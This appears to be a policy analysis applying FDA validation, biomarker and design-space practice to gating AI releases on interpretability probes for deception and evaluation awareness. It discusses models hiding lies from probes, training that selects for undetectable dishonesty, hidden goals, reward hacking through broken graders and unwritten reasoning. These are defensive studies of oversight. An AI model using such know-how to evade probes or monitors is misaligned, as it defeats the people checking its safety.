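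Robustness concerns the procedure itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did well on the maths organism only after they added an example of the organism's behaviour to the conversation. A result that depends this much on one choice by the investigator would fail the illustrative criterion. The most important missing experiment is to keep training a model under pressure to deceive and see whether the probe still works.

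A company would also have to repeat some of this work for each new model. ICH may require partial or full revalidation after a change to the test or the product, though it allows a shorter study when a company applies an established method to a similar product and can justify doing so. AI developers could try to argue that successive checkpoints of one training run are similar enough for a shorter study. But they would have to demonstrate that similarity, because the two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted quite differently to the same kind of steering.

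### Validating the process

Even an excellent test of the finished product isn't enough for the FDA. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which is still its final guidance on the subject, rests on the principle that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately assure quality. Manufacturers have to build quality into the product and control each step that produces it. They validate a process in three stages:

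1. In process design, the company learns how ingredients and settings affect the product, and decides what to control.
2. In process qualification, it checks the equipment and then makes commercial-scale batches under a written protocol.
3. In continued process verification, it collects data throughout routine production to detect unplanned changes.

The protocol in the second stage is the closest model for a gate. It specifies the manufacturing conditions, the tests, the acceptance criteria, the number of samples and the statistical methods. It also sets out how the company will handle deviations and results that don't conform. All relevant departments, including the quality unit, approve it before work starts. The usual staff then make the batches under normal conditions, but take more samples than routine production needs. The company cannot exclude data without a documented scientific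 reason, and the final report has to state clearly whether the process met the protocol's conditions.

Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need only modest changes to fit such a protocol. The team could still choose a steering strength that avoids damage and discard garbled transcripts, but it would first have to set the rules for both using other data. It would also have to report how many transcripts it discarded.

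The FDA does not necessarily require validated methods during product development, as long as the methods are scientifically sound. Tests that support the release of commercial batches must meet the full manufacturing rules. A similar division is sensible for interpretability. Researchers could use any tool to investigate odd findings, but they would need to validate a method before its results decide a release.

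Some properties are difficult to measure in a finished medicine. Viral contamination, for example, may not show up in any practical sample, so the FDA expects drug makers to pay special attention to operating limits and monitoring during manufacture. A hidden goal that affects a model's behaviour only in rare situations is similarly hard to detect in the finished model, which is a reason to control training as well as test the result. Drug makers have a formal version of this idea, called the design space.

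A factory repeats one process thousands of times, so its qualification batches are good evidence about later batches. The comparison is weaker for a frontier developer, who trains a model once and then changes the data, methods and scale for the next one. Continued verification transfers more easily, because a released model does the same kind of work millions of times. For this stage, the FDA wants manufacturers to set alert and action limits in advance, and to avoid both overreacting to single events and missing real changes.

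Manufacturers can sometimes sell a batch before completing the qualification protocol. The FDA expects this to be rare, for instance when a medically necessary drug is in short supply, and wants any such batch to be closely monitored. Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Claude Mythos Preview was closer to this exception than to the rule, because testers found the model's most concerning behaviours only after the hold ended.

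### Qualifying a biomarker for one decision

A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as blood pressure or the amount of a protein in urine. FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of evidence for a biomarker. Analytical validation shows that a test measures the biomarker well. Clinical validation shows that the biomarker is related to the outcome closely enough for the proposed use. A test can measure a biomarker precisely even when the biomarker predicts nothing useful. FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in August 2026.

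Qualification applies only within a context of use, meaning the exact decision and conditions for which a measurement has been shown to be suitable. The context of use specifies the type of biomarker, its purpose, the stage of drug development, and the patients or model system. Each application covers one context, and the FDA suggests starting with a narrow one and widening it as evidence grows.

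The amount of evidence a biomarker needs depends on how much harm its errors would do. Patients in a trial may suffer serious reactions if a safety biomarker misses early signs of toxicity, while a false alarm may keep a promising drug from reaching anyone. Companies can reduce both risks by using the new biomarker alongside existing safety checks. They can also take both risks into account when choosing the cut-off.

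The same dishonesty probe could therefore be good enough for one job and not another. If a company uses it only to decide which transcripts people read first, it has to do better than a random order. Before using it to delay a release, the company would want to know how often it wrongly flags a model. To approve a release because the probe flagged nothing, the company would need a reliable miss rate for every condition that matters, and nobody has measured one.

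The FDA also warns that picking the best of many candidates exaggerates how well it works. Nguyen and colleagues made this kind of selection when they searched for the best awareness probe on each dataset. Their search is a reasonable way to find a candidate, but the chosen probe then needs to be tested on independent data. Where possible, biomarker developers are expected to write the analysis plan before they can see which patients had which outcome.

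Few biomarkers get through the FDA's qualification programme. *New Study Shows Future Biomarker Development Needs Enhancements*, by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, counted 61 accepted projects but only eight qualified biomarkers. The number of qualified biomarkers later rose to 11, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. For surrogate endpoints, developing the qualification plan alone took a median of 47 months (Friends of Cancer Research's *Data-Driven Insights*). AI companies replace their frontier models much faster than that, so a qualification tied to one model would probably arrive too late to be useful.

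### When a surrogate misleads

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because they expect it to predict that outcome. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed this would save lives.

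The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those who responded well by the surrogate measure, meaning that the drugs suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on the drug or take a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. Their 1991 report found that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia or cardiac arrest accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

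Also in 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the true outcome:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. For a given value of the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment.

If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the last condition is

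P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In other words, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. The heart drugs met the first and third conditions. They also affected deaths, but by increasing them, through a route that the count of extra beats did not capture. The drugs could probably cause fatal arrhythmias themselves. The third condition requires only a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome, so meeting it did not rule out this harm.

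Proving that a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate is very hard, so researchers often pool many trials and test whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Bone density became the first surrogate endpoint to qualify under the FDA's current programme in this way. The FDA (2025) approved it on December 19 for a precise context of use. The percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, measured by a particular type of X-ray scan, can replace fractures as the endpoint in phase 3 trials for post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

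The work took 12 years, even though doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and the trials had already taken place. IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* attributes the delay to scattered data, slow regulators and a budget of about $2 million. Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders at UCSF, says the researchers had to negotiate for records held by many companies and ended up with data from 52 randomised trials and 160,000 patients. For both spine fractures and other fractures, changes in at least one measure of density accounted for more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented those fractures (R² above 0.65).

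An earlier trial found that fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures, and later studies showed that fluoride changed bone chemistry and made bones more brittle. IFP considers fluoride a special case, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work by changing how the body breaks down or builds bone. That reasoning also shows that a surrogate's validity depends on the kind of treatment, so a drug that works in a new way might need its own trial with fractures as the outcome.

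### An internal readout as a surrogate

When a company reads a model's activations before release, it uses them as a surrogate for what the model will do later. In Prentice's terms, the treatment is a change in training, the surrogate is the probe's score, and the outcome is serious misconduct in use. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Training might lower the score by making the model more honest, or by changing how it represents lies so that the probe no longer detects them, so two models with the same score could behave very differently.

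There is little evidence even for the third condition. The awareness features in the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 predicted misaligned responses only slightly better than chance when the model didn't mention a test. The better probes detect planted lies, but that doesn't show they can predict what a model will do weeks later in a situation nobody tested.

Interpretability measurements are also harder to qualify than medical ones. The bone density researchers had 160,000 patients, while each frontier company has a few dozen models at most, many of them descended from one another. There is no long record linking internal readings to later conduct, and serious incidents are too rare and varied to provide one quickly. Companies also change their training methods constantly, and any new method might improve the readings without improving conduct, as fluoride raised bone density without reducing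 fractures. Training can also reward a model for producing activations that pass a probe, whereas patients cannot learn to make a bone scan look better.

In other respects AI researchers have an easier task. They can copy a model, run it through the same situation a thousand times and change one thing at a time. They can also deliberately plant a flaw, which doctors can't ethically do to patients. They can therefore already test a narrower kind of surrogate by checking whether a probe's reading early in a task predicts misconduct later in the same task. Companies could collect thousands of such outcomes from tests and, with more difficulty, from monitored use. Because this evidence would come from many tasks but only one model, it would support monitoring that model much better than approving the next one.

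### The FDA's framework for AI models

The FDA has begun to apply the idea of a context of use to AI itself. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models whose outputs companies use as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It followed the agency's experience with more than 500 submissions that had AI components, as FDA explained when it announced the draft. The law firm summary Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes it as a way to establish the credibility of an output for a specific context of use, based on risk. The company goes through seven steps:

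1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including the model's role and any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk from using the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

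The risk in step 3 depends on the model's influence (how much the decision relies on its output) and the severity of the consequences if the decision is wrong. If a model's output alone determined which trial participants could go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, both would be high. If a company uses a model to check how full vials are and staff still test samples before release, the model's influence is lower. When a model proves inadequate at step 7, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, strengthen the validation, add safeguards, change the model or give up that use.

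The first AI tool to qualify for drug development has this kind of limited influence. AIM-NASH, which FDA qualified on December 8, 2025, scores fat, inflammation and scarring in liver biopsies. Pathologists then review the images themselves, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA qualifies 1st AI drug development tool for reading MASH images*. A dishonesty probe that picked out transcripts for people to read would have a similar role. If a developer could release a frontier model just because the probe flagged nothing, the probe's influence and the consequences of an error would both be as high as they can be.

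The US health department still listed FDA's AI guidance as a draft in July 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations about evidence for medicines, so any AI company that applied these seven steps to its own probes would be doing so voluntarily.

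## Could an approved range of training conditions replace a single pass mark?

An approved range of training conditions could help a developer decide when a new model needs fresh testing, but it could not replace pass marks. Developers would need pass marks to set the range, and they have no affordable way to check that range thoroughly at frontier scale. The idea comes from drug manufacturing, where it is called a design space: the set of combinations of ingredients and process settings that a company has shown to give acceptable quality.

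Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), a drug company proposes a design space and the regulator decides whether to approve it. If it is approved, the company can adjust its settings anywhere inside the space without this counting as a change. Moving outside the space is a change and normally starts a new approval process.

Design spaces are optional. In the minimal approach to development, a company fixes its process and tests during manufacture mainly to make go/no-go decisions. With a design space, it puts more of its effort into controlling the process and may need fewer tests of the finished product.

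### How drug makers map a process

A company that wants a design space goes through roughly these steps:

1. It describes what the medicine has to do, including its dose, purity and stability.
2. It identifies the critical quality attributes, which are the properties that must stay within limits for the medicine to be good. How much of a tablet dissolves is one.
3. It identifies the critical process parameters, which are the settings that affect those attributes when they vary.
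4. It runs experiments that change several parameters together, and fits equations to the results.
5. It proposes the region in which the equations predict acceptable quality.

Changing one parameter at a time is usually not enough for step 4. *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part II of III)* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2010), by a group of industry statisticians, explains that these experiments generally can't reveal interactions, such as when the effect of mixing time depends on mixing speed. Regulators therefore don't accept ranges found this way as a design space, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)*.

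ICH illustrates this with a tablet whose dissolution should be above 80%. Dissolution depends on two parameters of granulation, the step that turns powder into grains. Parameter 2 can range from 0 to 1.5 when parameter 1 is 46, and parameter 1 can range from 43 to 54 when parameter 2 is 0.8. A company can't combine these two ranges into one rectangle, because the acceptable range of each parameter depends on the value of the other.

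The company can register the full region with its curved boundary, or a smaller rectangle inside it, with parameter 1 between 44 and 53 and parameter 2 between 0 and 1.1. The setting (46, 1.3) is inside the curve but outside the rectangle, so a company that chose the rectangle would need new approval to use it. Some companies accept losing such settings because a rectangle is easier to work with. If the tablet also must not crumble too easily, that attribute has its own acceptable region, and the design space is where the two regions overlap.

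### When the average batch passes and most batches fail

The equations in step 4 usually predict the average batch, and real batches vary around the average. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* (2010) gives an example with one process setting, B, and one unwanted breakdown product, which must not exceed 1.00% of the tablet. The fitted line is

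average level = 0.72 + 0.57 × B.

At B = 0.49 the average is almost exactly 1.00%, so about half the batches at that setting would fail. The statisticians' remedy is for the company to leave a buffer by keeping B at or below −0.08, where the average is at most 0.67% and far fewer batches fail.

The problem gets worse with more criteria. If two independent criteria both have averages exactly on their limits, a batch meets both 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. With five such criteria, it meets them all about 3% of the time. Settings well away from the edge can also be poor. If a batch has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, it has only a 35% chance of meeting all ten. Correlation between criteria changes these figures. If the same batches always failed both criteria in the first example, half of all batches would meet both.

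The statistician John Peterson proposed a Bayesian solution in 2008. For each combination of settings x, the company calculates the probability that a future batch will meet every criterion at once:

P(x) = Pr(all quality attributes are within their limits | x, data).

The design space is then every x for which P(x) is at least some chosen level, such as 95%. To estimate P(x), the company simulates thousands of future batches at x and calculates the share that pass. Each simulated batch gets its own random variation and its own plausible version of the fitted equations, since a limited experiment leaves the equations uncertain. A smaller experiment leaves them more uncertain, so it tends to give a smaller design space.

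Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) applies this method to an early study of a drug ingredient. The chemists varied temperature, pressure, the amount of catalyst and reaction time, and the product had to meet four criteria, including purity above 95%. Even at the best settings, the chance of meeting all four was about 60–70%. A larger experiment and 30% less process variation would have raised that chance to 95% or more. In *The ICH Q8 Definition of Design Space* (2009), Lief also found that regions based on averages are too large and can contain settings with a low chance of success.

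The difference is not always so serious. In Peterson's later case study of an oven process, *Response surfaces, blocking, and split-plots*, even the worst setting in a cautiously drawn region based on averages had an 87% chance of meeting the specifications. The first published figure was lower because the code had confused standard deviations with variances. But a company can't know whether its own region is this reliable until it calculates the probabilities.

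For a frontier developer, the average matters even less. A drug company can discard one failed batch in ten and sell the other nine, but an AI company may train only one model under a given set of conditions, so it needs to know the chance that this model will meet every criterion.

### Training conditions as process parameters

Training has plausible counterparts to most parts of a design space.

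| Drug manufacture | Possible counterpart in training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical process parameters | Data mixture, reward design, types of training environment, length of reinforcement learning | Only the last is naturally a single number |
| Critical quality attributes | Misconduct in tests, answers that a probe flags as dishonest, unspoken evaluation awareness | No agreed limits, and the instruments miss things |
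| Designed experiments | Many small models trained under different conditions | Results may not carry over to large models |
| A batch | One training run | Frontier runs are few and expensive |

Training conditions are likely to interact here too. Long reinforcement learning might be harmful only when the model can cheat its graders. A team would miss this if it tested long runs only with well-built graders, or weak graders only in short runs.

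With four parameters at two levels each, trying every combination takes 2⁴ = 16 runs. Eight well-chosen runs could give a first impression, but they couldn't distinguish some interactions from one another. Trying every combination at three levels each, to map curved effects, takes 3⁴ = 81 runs, before any repeats to measure random variation. This is feasible with small models. The actual number of runs would be higher, since "data mixture" would in practice be dozens of parameters.

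The map would be useful only if training conditions shift internal readings in a regular way. Persona vectors, developed in 2025, are one tool for testing this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait, by taking the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups. Further training can change a model's character in unwanted ways, and researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait or suppress it by steering. Other researchers built ten vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

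A developer could turn a persona vector v into a quality attribute by measuring how far training moves the model along it:

shift = (average activation after training − average activation before) · v / ‖v‖,

with the same prompts both times. After repeating this for each small model, the developer could fit the shift as a function of the training conditions, as a chemist fits dissolution as a function of granulation settings. The vector would still need validation as a surrogate for the model's behaviour.

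Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6, which gave unexpected answers in Russian, and of two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that training changes what researchers can measure inside a model. But a design space also requires predicting the size of that change for each combination of training settings, and neither audit comes close to making that possible.

The training recipe's effect on model organisms is less encouraging because it is unpredictable, and a company can't reliably set an approved range of training conditions without being able to predict their effects. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now needs interpretability to anticipate, among other things, how training will shape a model's alignment.

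A map based on internal readings also carries a risk that doesn't arise in tablet manufacturing. Even if no one trains on the probe directly, a developer that keeps choosing the training conditions with the lowest dishonesty score may be selecting for models whose dishonesty the probe can't detect. The developer would need at least one good measure of dishonesty that played no part in choosing the conditions.

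### From small models to a frontier run

Drug makers also have a scale-up problem, because they typically develop a design space in small batches and then have to justify using it in a factory. When a design space covers several scales, ICH advises companies to describe it in terms that don't depend on scale. For example, if shearing during mixing can damage a product, they can specify the shear rate instead of the mixer's speed.

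It isn't clear what the equivalent of shear rate would be for a language model. The number of reinforcement learning steps is probably more like mixer speed, because the same number could affect a small model and a large one very differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a separate natural language autoencoder for each of three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, so a score of 10% may also mean different things on small and large models.

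Some quantities may still change predictably with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that evaluation awareness does so in open-weight models, so a developer might be able to extrapolate a trend from several sizes instead of reusing a limit set at one. This would work best for properties that small models already have to some degree.

An approved range mapped on small models would work badly for a capability that appears only at scale. If small models can't plan a deception at all, their deception readings would be low under every training condition, and the map would show no boundary. A larger model that could plan might be safe under some of those conditions and dangerous under others, but no number of experiments on small models would show which. Boundaries may also move from one model to the next. A limit that relied on written reasoning might be safe for earlier Claude models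 but too loose for Mythos 5.2, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Drug companies deal with this uncertainty by verifying the design space at full scale. The European Medicines Agency's *Points to consider for ICH Q8/Q9/Q10 guidelines* calls for an initial check before commercial manufacture and possibly more after a change of site, scale or equipment. Companies don't have to repeat all their small-scale experiments. *Pharmaceutical Technology* describes one option, which is to make two full-size batches at the worst acceptable settings, two at the target settings and preferably two at the best settings.

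For a frontier developer, that would mean six full training runs, which is far too many for one model. Two of them would deliberately use the conditions most likely to produce a misaligned model. A drug company can destroy a bad batch after testing it, but a capable misaligned model could do damage during the tests.

The European Medicines Agency and FDA's *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* (2013) says that companies need not verify the whole region or find the point at which the process fails. Initial verification often takes place only at or near the target settings. An AI developer could do the same with the training run it already planned, but one run is weak evidence. If only 65% of runs under some conditions would give an acceptable model, a single run would still have a 65% chance of passing. The agencies also warn that moving to an unverified part of an approved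 region may bring higher or unknown risks. Nearly all of a frontier developer's region would be unverified if only one point had been checked.

### Changes that should trigger new tests

The rule about leaving the design space is therefore the part most useful for AI. Even without a complete map of training conditions, a company can record which ones it has explored and at what scale, and require more evidence when a run goes beyond them. ICH also asks drug companies to identify the parameters they did not vary during development. A similar list would be valuable to an AI company because those are the conditions it knows least about.

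The rule could work as follows.

| Change in training | Response |
|---|---|
| Conditions stay within a range already checked at full scale | The usual release tests |
| Conditions move to a combination explored only in small models | Closer monitoring, with behavioural and internal tests at the next checkpoint |
| The run uses a new type of data, reward or environment, or a much larger scale | New qualification of the instruments and the model before staff use it |
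| A fault takes the run outside the explored conditions | Pause, investigate and record the cause before continuing |

The last row follows drug manufacturing practice, in which a company investigates and documents an accidental departure from the approved range as a deviation. In training, a broken grader might reward cheating for several days before anyone noticed. The model might look normal afterwards, but the company would know that part of the training had taken place under conditions nobody had studied. A list of triggers like this could fit into OpenAI's existing reviews of reinforcement learning runs.

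Almost every new generation of frontier models would fall into the third row, because developers keep increasing scale and inventing new training methods. For these models, the rule would work much like an ordinary gate on each release. The rule would make more difference to updates such as Mythos 5.2, where a company could use a written list of explored conditions to decide when it can build on its previous risk assessment.

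Even for updates, an approved range shouldn't remove the final tests. ICH lets drug companies replace some end-product testing with measurements taken during manufacture, but they must still set specifications that the product meets whenever it is tested. ICH also classes most mathematical models behind design spaces as medium-impact, because they help assure quality but aren't the only indicator of it. A map of training conditions should have no more influence than these models, at least until developers have compared its predictions with many full-scale runs.

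Developers can start making those comparisons during a run. Before training, the team could use its smaller models to predict an internal reading at each checkpoint, and write down a range around each prediction. The team would pause the run if a reading fell outside its range, because the model would be developing in a way they hadn't expected. This criterion is easier to set than a limit on how much deception is acceptable, although a wide enough range would never stop a run. A reading inside the range would also be weak evidence of safety, since a probe that had stopped working might give the low score the team predicted.

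When a drug company's process fails in a new part of an approved design space, the design space may be wrong. The company then has to report any change in the boundary to the regulator. An AI company that keeps its own record of the approved range could widen the range after a run had gone outside it and treat the run as normal. To prevent this, the company would need to file each version with someone outside the training team before the run begins.

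## What happens when criteria are chosen after the results are in?

People who choose a criterion after seeing the results can make almost anything pass. After American heart researchers had to start naming their main outcome before a trial began, the share of large trials that reported a significant benefit fell from 57% to 8%, although other things also changed in those years. Interpretability analysts have at least as many choices as medical researchers. AI companies have also rewritten their safety rules just as a new model was about to be tested against them. Some of those changes were sensible, so banning all changes would be too crude.

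### How a late criterion lets a model through

Suppose a team has 20 independent measures of deception, and a deceptive model has a 5% chance of passing each one. If the team picks one measure beforehand, it will wrongly pass the model 5% of the time. If it chooses after seeing all 20 results, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real measures overlap, which lowers this figure, but a team usually has far more than 20 ways to analyse a model.

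A team that chooses the limit after seeing the results can guarantee that the model passes. If a probe flags 12% of the model's answers, for example, the team can decide that anything up to 15% is acceptable. On paper, that limit looks the same as one set months earlier.

This can happen even when researchers are honest. When they get a bad result, they tend to look hard for a fault in the method, and they usually find one because every method has faults. They would probably have found faults behind the good results too, if they had looked as hard.

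In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr named a version of this problem HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Researchers do this when they present a hypothesis that came from the data as if they had held it all along. The hypothesis may well be true, but they can't test it with the same data that suggested it. In outcome switching, a similar problem in clinical trials, investigators plan to judge a treatment by one outcome, such as heart attacks, but then report another as the main result without disclosing the change.

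### Trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had declared the primary outcome of every later trial in a public registry before publishing the results, but had not done so for any of the earlier trials.

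Registration and publication date coincide perfectly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin checked several alternatives. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The researchers say their design can't show that registration caused the fall.

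Their best evidence for a causal role comes from the registered trials, where 12 of the 25 had a significant positive result on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to make those outcomes primary after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Registration alone doesn't stop outcome switching. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and compared the outcomes in each article with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry. Investigators had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. *COMPare* counted an outcome as correctly reported if the article declared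 the change, because there are often good reasons to change one.

This project measured how common undeclared changes were, but not what caused them or whether they made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that offers some evidence on the last question. Eight of the studies it covered examined the effect of switching and found that it favoured significant results in half of the trials.

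The journals' response is just as relevant to AI gates, because anyone could compare the plans with the articles, but the people with the authority to correct the record mostly chose not to. Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke.

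Psychology has tried a stronger remedy, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Registered reports limit both selective publication and flexible analysis, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers might also choose the format for ideas they are less sure about. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both contributed to the gap.

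Simply filing a plan seems to do less. Some comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered psychology studies, but a comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered found no such difference. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed. AI developers therefore probably need an outside reviewer who checks the plan before the test and can hold the team to it afterwards.

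### Testing until the batch passes

A laboratory can also keep its criterion and repeat the test until it gets the answer it wants. When a sample failed, Barr Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, sometimes retested it or took a new one, then released the batch after a passing result without establishing why the earlier test had failed. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance", and the US government sued the company over this and other manufacturing practices.

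In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), Judge Alfred Wolin condemned the practice, but he accepted that a batch with a single failing result need not always be rejected. If an investigation identifies and documents a laboratory error, such as a wrongly diluted sample, the retest can replace the original result. Otherwise the failure still counts. The company can retest, but its procedure must specify in advance when testing will end, and it must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then. It also can't save a batch by averaging a failure with later passes, because the average hides the variation that the failure revealed.

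The same distinction applies to AI. A team that finds it recorded activations from the wrong layer can document the mistake and rerun the test, but a surprising result alone doesn't justify a rerun.

### Aducanumab

The approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, involved harder judgements. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 patients. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains, but the primary outcome was a score for memory, thinking and daily life. Both trials failed a planned futility analysis, a check partway through of whether they still had a reasonable chance of success, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019.

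Patients had continued to attend visits while the analysts worked, so Biogen soon had more data. In October 2019, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded after all. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Biogen explained that a mid-trial protocol change had allowed more patients to receive the full dose, and that more of the patients in EMERGE had benefited from it than in ENGAGE. The futility analysis had also assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials, which turned out to be a poor assumption. These are good reasons to doubt the decision to stop. But Biogen looked for an explanation only after it knew that ENGAGE was the trial that had failed, and a different pattern of results would probably have suggested a different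 explanation.

In November 2020, FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. FDA's own statistical reviewer had also objected. At the same meeting, FDA staff told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

The FDA approved the drug on that basis in June 2021. It acknowledged that it was still uncertain whether patients benefited, but concluded that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help them and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm this. The law allows this kind of accelerated approval for serious diseases with few treatments. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

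The main problem was that the drug was almost certain to meet the new criterion, plaque reduction. Aducanumab had already reduced plaque in both trials, including the one in which patients did no better than those on placebo. The FDA therefore no longer had to decide which trial's clinical result was correct, although that was the most important question about the evidence.

The surrogate may still have some value. In 2023, FDA fully approved lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, after a trial in which it slowed decline by 27%. This makes FDA's belief about plaque look more reasonable but doesn't show that aducanumab worked. Biogen dropped aducanumab in 2024, before the confirmatory trial had finished, saying it wanted to use the resources elsewhere.

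An AI company could easily repeat this sequence. Suppose a model fails a behavioural test and the team finds a plausible fault in the test. The team then notices that the model's deception probe gives a low reading, and releases the model on that basis. Even if the team is right about the fault, it has replaced a failed measure with one it already knew the model would pass.

### The choices open to an interpretability analyst

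Every number in an interpretability finding depends on choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The audits and probe studies discussed earlier show how much these choices can affect the results.

| Choice | Effect in a published case |
|---|---|
| Layer | Reading near a model's midpoint revealed the idea behind its hidden goal; reading later layers revealed only some of its separate biases |
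| Token position | Samples of 50 random tokens often missed the passage in which Claude Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicion of a test |
| Feature | Suppressing different awareness directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave misbehaviour rates from 0% to 8–9% |
| Prompt set | One probe caught 94% of denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users |
| Steering strength | Anthropic tuned it by hand to get the largest effect without obvious damage |
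| Threshold | Correcting how the code set it cut one probe's detection rate from 96% to 73.2% |

Even a modest set of options, such as ten layers, three rules for choosing tokens, five features, four prompt sets and three thresholds, gives 10 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,800 possible analyses, not counting steering experiments. Many would give similar answers, but a team that wanted a particular result would have a good chance of finding an analysis that produced it.

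Some methods also produce convincing findings when no real effect exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

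The AI equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a small language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, which would normally count as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The researchers then randomised the model's weights 100 times and trained the same kind of probe on each version. At no layer did the probes on the trained model do significantly better than those on the random versions.

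The test can also confirm a finding. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random models. Researchers studying another model, Pythia, tested whether probes could read a place's location from its name. They randomised the layers but kept the original word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each word. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and by the last layers the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones. So a probe can succeed because the input already contains the answer, and the comparison shows how much the model's own processing adds.

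The calculation is simple. If an analyst applies a method to B randomised models, and k of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such comparisons need little computing, even for large models. For a dishonesty gate, the check would show whether a probe was detecting something the model had computed or just suspicious words in the prompt.

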